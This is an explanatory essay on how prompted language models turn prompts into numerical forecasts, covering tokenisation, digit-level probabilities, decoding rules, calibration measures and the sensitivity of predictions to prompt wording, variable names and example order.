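# Why predictions from prompted language models are hard to explain, and what that means for trusting them

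## What would it mean to explain a number that a language model predicts?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a given text continues. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing and use them to run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because text can contain numbers, people have also begun to use language models for forecasting. They put data or a question into the prompt (the text given to the model) and take a number from the reply. That number is a forecast if it estimates an unknown quantity, whether the quantity lies in the future or is merely unknown to the person asking. With several much older statistical forecasting methods, anyone can work out why the method produced a particular number. This is a good deal harder with a language model, and it is not even obvious what a successful explanation would look like.

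### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest way to predict numbers with a language model is to have it continue a series of measurements. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote out the past values of series such as Australian wine sales as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them. Without further training for the task, the models had the lowest or second-lowest average error on three collections of test series, compared with methods designed for forecasting.

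A second case is medical. In *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the records of 47,468 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, into sentences giving details such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. They then prompted GPT-4 to reply with only the person's percentage risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. More recent work gives the model longer records. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), the prompt contains as much of a patient's recent history as fits, and the model must reply with a probability between 0 and 1 that a named condition will occur.

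The third case is the probability of a news event. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also includes summaries of retrieved news articles and the rule for scoring the answer.

Forecasts of this last kind are now accurate enough that people will want to act on them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several AI systems that were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26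 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The leading system in the Institute's ranking writes its own sub-questions, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models, so its output takes more explaining than a single reply to a single prompt.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text: a word, part of a word, a digit or a few digits together. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention step lets the list at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that "150" can become the blood pressure of a 60-year-old smoker. Its feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026)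 writes the whole operation as a running sum:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Activations are the intermediate numbers a language model computes. After the last layer, the model converts the final list of activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses those probabilities to pick the next token. A predicted number may take one token or several, and how its digits together form a forecast needs a separate explanation.

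Developers train the model by showing it existing text and adjusting its internal settings, billions of them in a large model, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. They usually then train it further to follow instructions. Nobody writes a rule about blood pressure or December wine sales into the model at any stage.

The prompt can also contain in-context examples, which are pairs of inputs and outputs that the model uses to predict a new output without retraining. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Mixtral-8×7B Instruct ten American houses with their prices and had it predict the prices of others. Adding more features of each house did not improve the forecasts when the features were listed as numbers without labels, but it did when the same numbers were labelled ("Living Space", "Number of Bedrooms").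 Ten houses are too few for the model to learn from scratch what a bedroom is worth, so it presumably used something it had learned in training, which nobody can see by looking at the prompt.

### Two methods that come with explanations

Compare a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented weights, that a formula for heart risk in percent reads

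risk = −30 + 0.4 × age + 0.1 × systolic blood pressure + 5 if the person smokes.

The formula gives a 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150 a risk of −30 + 24 + 15 + 5 = 14%, and a 55-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 135 a risk of 5.5%. Of the 8.5-point difference, 2 points come from age, 1.5 from blood pressure and 5 from smoking. We therefore know exactly how the formula reached both numbers, though its weights may be wrong. The weights also don't show that giving up smoking would lower the risk by 5 points, because a regression can pick up correlations that are not causes.

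A Gaussian process is more flexible. The modeller states how strongly two values should resemble each other depending on how far apart they are, without fixing the shape of the curve. Suppose temperatures vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the correlation between two days d days apart is exp(−d²/200). If the only reading so far, ten days ago, was 2 degrees above average, its correlation with today's temperature is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The forecast for today is then 0.61 × 2 = 1.2 degrees above average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Someone who finds this forecast odd can check the reading and the stated assumptions, because the forecast follows entirely from them.

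Requeima and colleagues set out to get the same sort of output from a language model. Its predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all the numbers it could give. Users state their assumptions in ordinary words. Llama-3-70B put about half of its predictive distribution below zero when the prompt described two data points as January temperatures in Montreal, and the distribution moved above zero when the prompt described the same points as May temperatures. This is convenient and often works. On ten of twelve artificial test functions, Mixtral-8×7B gave the true values a higher probability than a Gaussian process did. However, the Gaussian process used one general-purpose assumption about smoothness throughout, and a modeller who knew that a series was periodic could have specified that.

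The user cannot see how the model turned the word "January" into a distribution. In an appendix on the method's limitations, Requeima and colleagues conceded that its results are "inherently less interpretable" than those of a Gaussian process, where the modeller encodes the assumptions explicitly. They wrote that, for now, users have to rely on empirical demonstrations that the predictions are well calibrated. This is an early and unusually frank statement of the problem. Whether a good record is an adequate substitute for an explanation is still in dispute.

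### What a good record consists of

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster estimates that a hundred patients each have a 20% risk of falling ill, about twenty of them should do so.

One of two common measures is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that the score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1, and that always answering 50% gives 0.25. Because the error is squared, a confident miss scores much worse than a hesitant one. Li and colleagues give the example of forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95, which amount to the same yes-or-no prediction. If the event does not happen, they score 0.30 and 0.90. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that the score also rewards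 honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. Researchers compute it by sorting forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities, then finding the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

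Ten imaginary patients show how the measures differ. One of the first five has a heart attack, and so do three of the other five.

| Forecaster | Stated risk, first five | Stated risk, other five | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 40% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.265 |

B is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between patients. C ranks the patients in the same order as A but has a worse Brier score than B because its risk estimates are far too high.

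GPT-4 behaved rather like C in the heart study. Han and colleagues measured ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who developed the disease had received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. GPT-4 reached 0.725, close to two standard medical scores, the Framingham score (0.728) and the ACC/AHA score (0.733). But among the 21,268 people GPT-4 placed at high risk, its median forecast was 27.3%, while 11.2% had a cardiovascular event within ten years. The ACC/AHA score's median for the same people was 12.1%.

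GPT-4 is an old model, but other models show the same pattern. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which covers 31 datasets, reports that models often rank risks correctly but misjudge their absolute size. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a general-purpose open model prompted for clinical risks had an average ECE of 0.239. A model trained specifically for the task reached 0.038, so the problem can be fixed, at least where there are outcomes to train on. Many studies would not detect it because, according to *CURA* (2026), the great majority of work on clinical language models tests ranking and largely neglects calibration.

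The record has two more limits. A low Brier score may only reflect the mix of questions. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.183 and 0.192, but giving every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes, scores about 0.216, which is not much worse. A hospital also cannot simply rely on another hospital's evidence, because good calibration in one setting often doesn't hold in another. *MedJev* (2026) stresses that calibration needs checking when a disease is more or less common among the patients at hand than in the model's training data.

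### Four questions in one

Suppose GPT-4 puts a patient's ten-year risk at 27%, and she asks why. She could be asking at least four different things.

She may want to know which parts of her record mattered. The natural test is to change or delete part of it and see whether the predicted number changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such methods, called input attribution. The simplest removes one token and measures the change in the probability of the answer. The result can look much like the regression's list of contributions, but the regression's weights are the same for every patient, while this list holds for one prompt and may change if the prompt is reworded.

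Or she may be asking what computation took place between the record and the number. Ferrando and colleagues show that the score a model gives each candidate token, before it turns the scores into probabilities, is a sum, as in regression, with a term for each component of each layer. But a term might be the contribution of one attention unit in layer 17, whose output depends on everything the earlier layers did. Getting from a list of such terms to "it added something for smoking" takes a lot more work, and may not succeed.

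Explaining a prediction can also mean identifying what in the model's training produced it. GPT-4's risk figures followed the ACC/AHA score closely, with a correlation of 0.88. The model may have learned this pattern from the published guidelines, or from many remarks about smokers with high blood pressure. Han and colleagues could not tell, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. Even a complete list of the training documents would not show which of them led to the predictions.

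Finally, she may want reasons that would justify the number, which is probably what most patients have in mind. Those reasons may be unrelated to how the model produced it. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) gives an example. Eleven models read 30 invented case histories and assigned each patient a risk category under European guidelines, which rest on a published formula, SCORE2. The models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly, but even the best model's agreement with a panel of cardiologists was only 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the researchers applied the formula to the models' extracted values by ordinary calculation, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. That calculation justifies the recalculated risk, and a doctor can check it line by line, but it doesn't explain the model's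 original answer, except to suggest that the model did not carry out the formula correctly.

A prediction is easiest to justify in the heart case because an accepted formula exists. For a series of measurements, the justification might be an argument that the seasonal pattern will hold. For a one-off political event, the only justification is the usual mix of base rates and current evidence, which well-informed people disagree about.

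Whichever question she has in mind, she could ask the model. Gruver and colleagues list the ability to query language models about their predictions as one of their attractions. The reply will usually be fluent and medically sensible, which makes it plausible, but it is faithful only if it reports what produced the answer. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful because the model generates it like any other text, by predicting likely tokens, and a likely explanation of a high heart risk mentions cholesterol whether or not cholesterol affected the number. A result from Han and colleagues gives reason to be wary. When they left all the cholesterol and triglyceride values out of the prompt, GPT-4's AUROC went from 0.725 to 0.722. That does not prove that a reply citing this patient's cholesterol would be unfaithful, since her own predicted risk might have changed considerably while the ranking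 of the whole group hardly changed. To find out, someone would have to take the cholesterol out of her record and run the prompt again.

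## How does a prompt become a number?

Suppose the patient's doctor removes the cholesterol value from her record, and the model's reply changes from 27% to 24%. To interpret that three-point difference, it helps to know how the model produced each number. A program called a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, the model writes its reply one token at a time, and ordinary code converts the digits in the reply into a number. At nearly every step, someone has made a choice that can change the forecast, and most of these choices have nothing to do with heart disease.

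### Cutting numbers into tokens

Llama-2's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, but other tokenisers group digits together. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of 0.1875, which GPT-4o has to write as four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". GPT-3 split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit could change all the pieces. These splits ignore place value because many tokenisers give a token to any string that is common in their training text, which keeps the number of tokens low.

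Newer models still split numbers into tokens differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while recent Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. So 100 is one token for Llama-3 and three for Qwen.

The tokeniser doesn't encode the size of a number. It treats 153 and 154 as separate vocabulary entries, no more alike than 153 and an unrelated word. Training doesn't directly correct this. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) points out that if the right answer is 1.0, a method that minimises squared error penalises 0.9 less than 0.1, whereas next-token training treats both as the wrong text. Anything a model has learned about which numbers are close together comes from how people use numbers in writing.

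In 2023, the formatting of numbers in a prompt could decide whether a forecast succeeded. In their LLMTime method, Gruver and colleagues put spaces between digits so that GPT-3 would read each one separately. They also put commas between measurements and dropped the decimal points, so that 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 became "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". The spaces improved GPT-3's forecasts of Australian wine sales but made LLaMA-2's worse, because LLaMA-2's tokeniser already separated digits. GPT-4 sometimes forecast worse than GPT-3. The researchers blamed GPT-4's tokeniser and poor calibration, and thought the poor calibration probably came from the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

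### The probability of a whole number

The model gives probabilities for one token at a time. To get the probability of a number written with tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_K, we multiply:

P(number | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(t_K | prompt, t₁, …, t_{K−1})

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any tokeniser. Each factor depends on the digits already written, so the probability that the second digit is 5 can be quite different after a 1 than after a 2.

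Quantities such as temperature vary continuously, while a model can only write finitely many digits. Requeima and colleagues, building on LLMTime, therefore treat each written number as a bin. With one decimal place, "1.0" stands for every value from 1.0 up to 1.1:

P(1.0 ≤ y < 1.1) = P("1") × P("." after "1") × P("0" after "1.")

If these three probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, the bin has a probability of 0.12. Dividing this by the bin's width of 0.1 gives a probability density of 1.2, the quantity needed for a comparison with a Gaussian process. Each further decimal digit splits every bin into ten.

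For whole numbers, P("1") × P("2" after "1") is the probability that the text *begins* with 12, which includes 120, 125 and 1200. LLMTime did not separate these cases. Requeima and colleagues put an end marker, in practice a line break, after every number in the prompt so that the model would end its own number in the same way. The probability of 12 is then P("1") × P("2" after "1") × P(end after "12"). If the text begins with 12 with probability 0.3, and a line break follows 60% of the time, then the probability of 12 is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.12 belongs to longer numbers.

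The method still involves some judgement. It ignores every token that cannot be part of a number, so it gives a complete distribution even when the model would most likely have replied "it depends". The bins also may not match what the text means. Someone who writes 12 may mean anything from 11.5 to 12.5, but the bin runs from 12 to 13. Requeima and colleagues compared their distributions with 1,000 sampled replies at each point and found them visually similar. They also stated that all their models write one digit at a time, but Llama-3, which they used in some experiments, does not. Llama-2 and Mixtral do, so the error doesn't affect their main comparison with Gaussian processes, which used Mixtral.

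A bigger practical limit is access to the model's weights (its internal settings). The method requires loading them into memory, and OpenAI keeps the weights of its GPT models confidential, so Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) did not run it on those models in *Context is Key*. The usual alternative is to send the same prompt many times and count the replies, which is slow. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) looks for a way to avoid generating the digits at all.

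### Which number is the prediction?

A hypothetical model forecasts how many patients a clinic will admit tomorrow. It writes one digit per token and always stops after two digits. The probabilities below are invented.

- The first digit is 1, 2 or 3, with probability 0.40, 0.35 or 0.25.
- After a 1, the digit 4 has probability 0.19 and every other digit has 0.09.
- After a 2, the digit 5 has probability 0.9 and 4 has 0.1.
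- After a 3, the digit 0 has probability 0.8 and 1 has 0.2.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Here it picks 1, then 4, so the forecast is 14. But the probability of 14 is only 0.40 × 0.19 = 0.076, whereas 25 has 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, about four times as much. Greedy decoding misses 25 because it picks the first digit without accounting for the probabilities of the second. The 0.40 for a first digit of 1 is split among ten numbers, while 25 alone gets 90% of the 0.35 for a first digit of 2.

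We could also take the median. The numbers from 10 to 19 have a total probability of 0.40. Adding the probability of 24 brings the total to 0.435, and adding that of 25 takes it past 0.5, so the median is 25. The mean is 0.40 × 14.45 + 0.35 × 24.9 + 0.25 × 30.2, or about 22.0. The table shows how each forecast would do if the model's probabilities were correct.

| Forecast | Rule | Chance of being exactly right | Average error | Average squared error |
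|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Greedy decoding | 7.6% | 8.8 | 110 |
| 25 | Most probable number, and also the median | 31.5% | 5.6 | 54 |
| 22.0 | Mean | 0 | 6.1 | 46 |

Which of these numbers counts as the model's prediction depends on how we penalise mistakes, according to Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*. The most probable number is the best choice if only an exact hit counts, the median if the penalty grows in proportion to the error, and the mean if it grows with the square of the error. The mean here is 22, which the model would never write because its probability is zero. A chatbot usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a user who asks once might see any of the fourteen possible numbers.

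The forecast also depends on the tokeniser. Suppose another model had a single token for each two-digit number and gave every number the same probability as above. Greedy decoding would then forecast 25 admissions in one step, where the first model forecast 14, even though the two models have identical predictive distributions.

I made this distribution deliberately awkward, and on real tasks the choice of rule seems to matter much less.

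Lukasik and colleagues tested PaLM-2 models on scoring the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Averaging sampled replies instead of decoding greedily cut the smallest model's typical error from 1.08 to 1.03, and the largest model's only from 0.63 to 0.61. Su and Lease compared a single written answer with the average of several samples for four newer open models on six datasets. The correlation with the true values was 0.55 for the single answer and 0.56 for the average. So the decoding rule probably has little effect on a model's overall accuracy, though it can still cause a single surprising prediction.

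Many current models write out their reasoning first, which adds another layer. The probability of a number is then a sum over every text r that the model could have written before it:

P(number | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(number | prompt, r)

Nobody can add up all those texts. The digit probabilities at the end of one reply apply only to the reasoning in that reply. If that reasoning closes with "so roughly 25%", the model is almost certain to answer 25, even if it might have reached a different number on another run. To see the real spread, one has to run the whole prompt repeatedly.

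### How separate digits can form a smooth curve

*Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) explains how a series of separate choices between digits can produce a distribution resembling a bell curve. Take a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. The first digit determines whether it lies in the lower or upper half, and each later digit halves the remaining interval. The digits 0, 1, 1 narrow the interval to 0–½, then ¼–½, then ⅜–½. The possible digit sequences therefore form a tree of ever narrower bins. In decimal, three choices among ten digits distinguish 1,000 bins, so the model never has to choose among all 1,000 at once.

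Song and Bahri also proved how close such a model can get to a smooth density f. Apart from small terms, the expected squared error, added up over the interval, is

(4^(−k) / 12) × ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k / N

where k is the number of binary digits and N the number of training examples. With each extra digit the bins follow the curve more closely and the first term falls to a quarter. The second term doubles, because the same examples have to fill twice as many bins. For a bell curve and 16,384 examples, the best length was about five digits, or 32 bins. The proof assumes that the model can fit any distribution over strings of that length and that training finds the best fit. With only 1,024 examples and many digits, the trained models actually did better than the formula, perhaps because they tend to learn smooth shapes and so ignore some of the noise.

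This shows that a model can in principle produce a sensible distribution by writing digits, but the result may not carry over to a prompted chatbot, because Song and Bahri trained small networks on the task at hand and allowed them to write only valid numbers. They describe this as an ideal case that general language models only approximate. Requeima and colleagues do provide some direct evidence for prompted models, though. When they gave Llama-3-70B 100 points from a process with two separate likely outcomes, its predictive distribution also had two peaks.

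Writing a number digit by digit also has a weakness, because some digits matter far more than others. An error in the last decimal place is harmless, but an extra digit before the decimal point makes the forecast about ten times larger. Song and Bahri note that even a tiny probability of such an outlier can ruin the average of a set of samples. This is a good reason to use the median instead, as LLMTime did with 20 samples and Requeima and colleagues did, usually with 50.

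### Asking for several numbers

Often people want more than one forecast, such as the temperature on each of the next two days. One option is to ask about each day in a separate prompt and multiply the probabilities:

P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt)

This treats the two days as unrelated once the data are known. If the model is unsure whether a warm spell is coming, it may forecast a warm Monday and a cold Tuesday as readily as two warm days. The other option is to add the first forecast to the prompt before asking for the next:

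P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁)

If the prompt for Tuesday's forecast includes Monday's weather, a warm Monday can make a warm Tuesday more likely. But the joint forecast may depend on which day we ask about first. Suppose the model gives a warm Monday a probability of 0.5 and, with a warm Monday in the prompt, gives a warm Tuesday 0.8. The probability of two warm days is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If we start with Tuesday, the model might give a warm Tuesday 0.6 and then a warm Monday 0.75, which makes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. In a proper joint distribution, both orders must give the same result. A language model computes each of the four probabilities separately from a different prompt, and nothing forces the two products to be equal.

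Requeima and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking for the same values in ten random orders. The results varied fairly little, and every order gave the true values a higher joint probability than separate prompts did. In one test, on a quadratic curve, forecasting in sequence raised the probability density at each true value by a factor of about 1.6, while the average error of the individual forecasts hardly changed (0.053 and 0.049). They leave users to choose between a mathematically valid process and better predictions. The choice is easy for a time series because its values have a natural order. A patient's risks of stroke and kidney failure have no such order, so a doctor who asked for both in one conversation might get different numbers by swapping the questions.

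### Format, order and scale

The layout of the data in the prompt also affects the prediction. Requeima and colleagues tested this on three artificial curves, giving the model pairs of x and y values and asking for y at new values of x.

The prompt's format had a moderate effect on accuracy. The prompt needed one separator between x and y and a different one between pairs. Llama-2-70B's average error on one curve was 0.110 when a comma separated x from y but nothing separated the pairs, and 0.074 when each pair had its own line. Labelling the values "x=" and "y=" made the prompt easier for people to read but did not consistently improve accuracy.

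The order of the in-context examples had a much larger effect. On the same data from the quadratic curve, Mixtral's average error was 0.246 when the examples ran from the smallest x to the largest, 0.095 when they were in random order, and 0.049 when those closest to the new point came last. Requeima and colleagues suggest that putting the nearest examples last cues the model to give them more weight, which is plausible but untested. A Gaussian process would have given the same forecast for all three orders. Language models' forecasts also change with other details that should be irrelevant, such as the names of the variables.

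The scale of the y values mattered less. After correcting for the change of units, errors tended to be somewhat larger when the values ran from −1000 to 1000 than when they ran from 0 to 1, presumably because the model had to write more digits and sometimes a minus sign. LLMTime rescales its data partly to save tokens. Requeima and colleagues mostly kept the original units, reasoning that they give the model useful context. For example, a price of 385,000 suggests a house, and rescaling it to 0.385 would remove that clue.

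### How accurate the results are

With these settings, LLM Processes, the method of Requeima and colleagues, did well against competing methods of the time. With Mixtral, it gave the true values a higher probability than a Gaussian process did on most of the twelve test functions, and its average error was equal or smaller on eight of them. On London temperatures recorded after Llama-2's release, it beat LLMTime when both used the same model, and its lead grew as the researchers removed more of the data.

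*LLM Processes* also compares its method with that of *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024), which gave models 50 in-context examples and took the single number they returned, with the randomness turned off. When both methods used Llama-2-7B, LLM Processes had the smaller error in 78 of 100 trials, and its average error was 0.84 against 3.14. It differed in two ways, sorting the examples by distance and taking the median of many samples, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Sorting had a large effect in the other tests, which suggests that it accounts for much of the improvement.

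Later results are more mixed. Williams and colleagues built 71 forecasting tasks in which the accompanying text contains essential information, such as that a cash machine will be out of order next week. They compared LLM Processes with asking for the whole series in one reply. On their error score, where lower is better, Llama-3-70B scored 0.236 with LLM Processes before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.539 afterwards. The instruction-trained version scored 0.286 when asked for the whole series at once. Mixtral's scores barely changed with instruction training, so the effect isn't general, but training that isn't aimed at forecasting can still greatly change a model's predictive distribution.

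### Where the probabilities come from

The steps above fully explain how 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 turn into 14, 25 or 22, but not why the model gave the digit 1 a probability of 0.40. Part of the reason may be a general tendency to start numbers with 1 that has nothing to do with the clinic. *Benford's Curse* (2025) points out that the first digit tends to be small in many real collections of numbers, so number tokens are probably very unevenly represented in training text.

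Experiments by Vacareanu and colleagues show that even when a model's forecasts are excellent, we may not know how it made them. In one experiment, the true relationship was a straight line and only one of three inputs mattered. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, close to the 0.12 of linear regression, which assumes a straight line. GPT-4's error was 2.26, and that of random forests, a standard statistical method, was 5.32. Anyone can look up the slope that the regression used. Claude may have estimated a slope too, or it may have done something that has no simple name. It also beat methods that average the most similar examples, which is evidence against it having done the same. Vacareanu and colleagues conclude only that the mechanism must be more sophisticated than rules such as repeating the average of past values. We cannot identify the mechanism from the predicted digits alone,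 because very different computations could produce the same token probabilities.

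## Which parts of the prompt move the number?

When the doctor deleted the cholesterol value, the forecast fell from 27% to 24%. Anyone can run this experiment, because it needs no access to the model's weights. But chatbot replies are partly random, so the unaltered record might also have produced 24% on a second try. To attribute the drop to the deletion, the doctor would have to send both versions several times and check that the forecasts differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

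Current models' forecasts vary only modestly when the same request is repeated, at least on average. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, forecast the results of economics experiments from their published plans, then repeated the same requests. The two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts moved by about 0.011 standard deviations of the outcome between runs, while their average error was 0.098.

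### Changes that should not matter

A regression gives the same forecast whatever we call its variables and however we order the data. Liu and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. They invented their data, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Each case had ten random inputs and an outcome

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀ + ε

where the weights β were fixed numbers between 0 and 1 and ε was a small random error. GPT-4o-mini received 10, 20 or 500 in-context examples and predicted y for 1,000 new cases. The researchers then made one of five changes to the prompt, none of which altered the task, and calculated

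sensitivity = |average error before − average error after| / average error before.

These are the results when the inputs followed a bell curve:

| Change to the prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "X0", "X1" and so on as "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| List the ten inputs in a different order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| Round the numbers from 15 decimal places to 10 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
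| Replace sentences with JSON, a data format used by programmers | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Reverse the order of the examples | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% |

Skewing the inputs, so that many values were small and a few were large, made some effects larger and others smaller. With ten examples, renaming the variables shifted the average error by 82%, and reversing the order of the examples raised it from 0.875 to 1.480, a shift of 69%. Always answering with the average outcome gives an error of 1.587, so the reversal erased most of what the model had gained from the examples. Adding a sentence saying that the examples were in no particular order reduced the reversal's effect to 44%. With 500 examples, the reversal shifted the error by only 2%, and adding the sentence raised that to 6%.

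Ten examples barely determine ten unknown weights, so any forecast has to rest partly on something other than the data. This may justify large errors, but not errors that change with the names. A regression fitted to the same ten examples would be just as uncertain, but renaming would not affect its predictions. More data did not reliably solve the problem. With 500 examples, renaming shifted the error by only 6% when the inputs were skewed, but by 29% in the bell-curve case.

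The sensitivity formula can also hide changes, because it compares averages. With 20 examples, listing the inputs in a different order changed the average error by only 0.1%. But individual forecasts changed significantly more than they did between two identical runs. Some got better and others got worse, so the changes cancelled out in the average. A patient would care about the change in her own forecast.

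Liu and colleagues looked for a cause in Llama-3-8B, whose weights are public. They measured its attention scores, which indicate how heavily the computation at one position draws on each earlier position. While writing its forecast, the model attended most to the first and last examples, and within each example to the first and last variables. When the researchers shuffled the variables, the model still attended most to the first and last positions, which now held different variables. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for the order effects, because a high attention score doesn't show that an example changed the forecast. Also, none of the five changes shifted Llama's average error by more than 10%, and the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4o-mini, where the big shifts occurred.

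### Names and number formats

Newer models have long since replaced both of these. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five much more capable ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 20 real scientific datasets. The study kept the order of rows and columns fixed, so it did not test whether these models are sensitive to order, as GPT-4o-mini is, but it shows how much meaningful names can matter.

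The researchers scored forecasts by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Labelling the variables with their real names, compared with no names, raised the median R² by 0.34 with five in-context examples but by only 0.04 with 100. When the researchers attached the names to the wrong variables, most of the gain disappeared even with five examples. A mislabelled column in a hospital's records could therefore spoil a language model's forecast, though it would not affect a regression as long as the mistake was consistent.

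In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues separated the influence of the names from that of the examples. One task was to predict how far a beam bends. Doubling a beam's width halves the bend, but doubling its depth cuts it to an eighth. In every example the width and depth were equal, so the numbers gave no evidence of which input had the stronger effect. The models' predictions followed the names. Across 25 tasks of this kind, swapping the two names reversed the predicted relationship in 69% of comparisons.

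The researchers then added examples that contradicted the names. The forecasts moved towards the examples, but more slowly than when the inputs had neutral labels. The influence of the names varied greatly between models. On a scale where 1 means that forecasts follow only the names and 0 that they follow only the examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04. So two models can rely on different parts of the same prompt. An explanation that lists only a patient's measurements is also incomplete, because the labels are inputs too.

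How numbers are written can also matter. Much of Europe writes 922,436.38 as 922.436,38. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 336 calculations in six number formats. They fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that the odds of a correct answer in the European format were about a tenth of those in the American one. Most models did fairly well when they could reply in any format, but much worse when they had to reply in the format of the question. Naming the separators in the prompt hardly helped, but adding two worked examples multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about five.

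Reddy and colleagues suspect that training data is partly responsible, because groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in it as internet addresses. They tested arithmetic, without tools or prompts to reason step by step, so their figures don't carry over to forecasting. Still, anyone who pastes laboratory results from another country into a prompt would do well to convert the number format first.

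### Wording and news

People have worked hard to find the right prompt wording for questions about events. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variants. Some variants asked for the historical frequency of similar events, some told the model to reason step by step, and others offered to tip it. Four models from 2024 answered the same 100 questions with each prompt.

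In the main analysis, 35 of the 37 variants had no statistically significant effect on the Brier score, and the other two made it worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts from an initial probability and updates it on the evidence, raised the score by 0.030. That is a serious loss, since the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A simpler analysis found small benefits from asking about historical frequencies. In a second study with longer prompts and two reasoning models, only one of 18 prompts had a significant effect, and that prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, made the forecasts worse.

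Wording had little effect on average accuracy, but it did change the forecasts. They were on average 13 percentage points away from 50% with the plain prompt and 20 points away with the Bayesian prompt. An emotional appeal left the mean Brier score unchanged, but the changes in score on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.091. For comparison, moving a forecast from 50% to 60% improves the score by 0.09 if the event happens. Schoenegger and colleagues ran each prompt only once per question, so some of this variation may be random, although they set the models to be as predictable as possible.

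Vivalt more recently found a similar result for average accuracy. Two alternative prompts, including one with an instruction to consider the relevant literature, made little difference to the models' errors.

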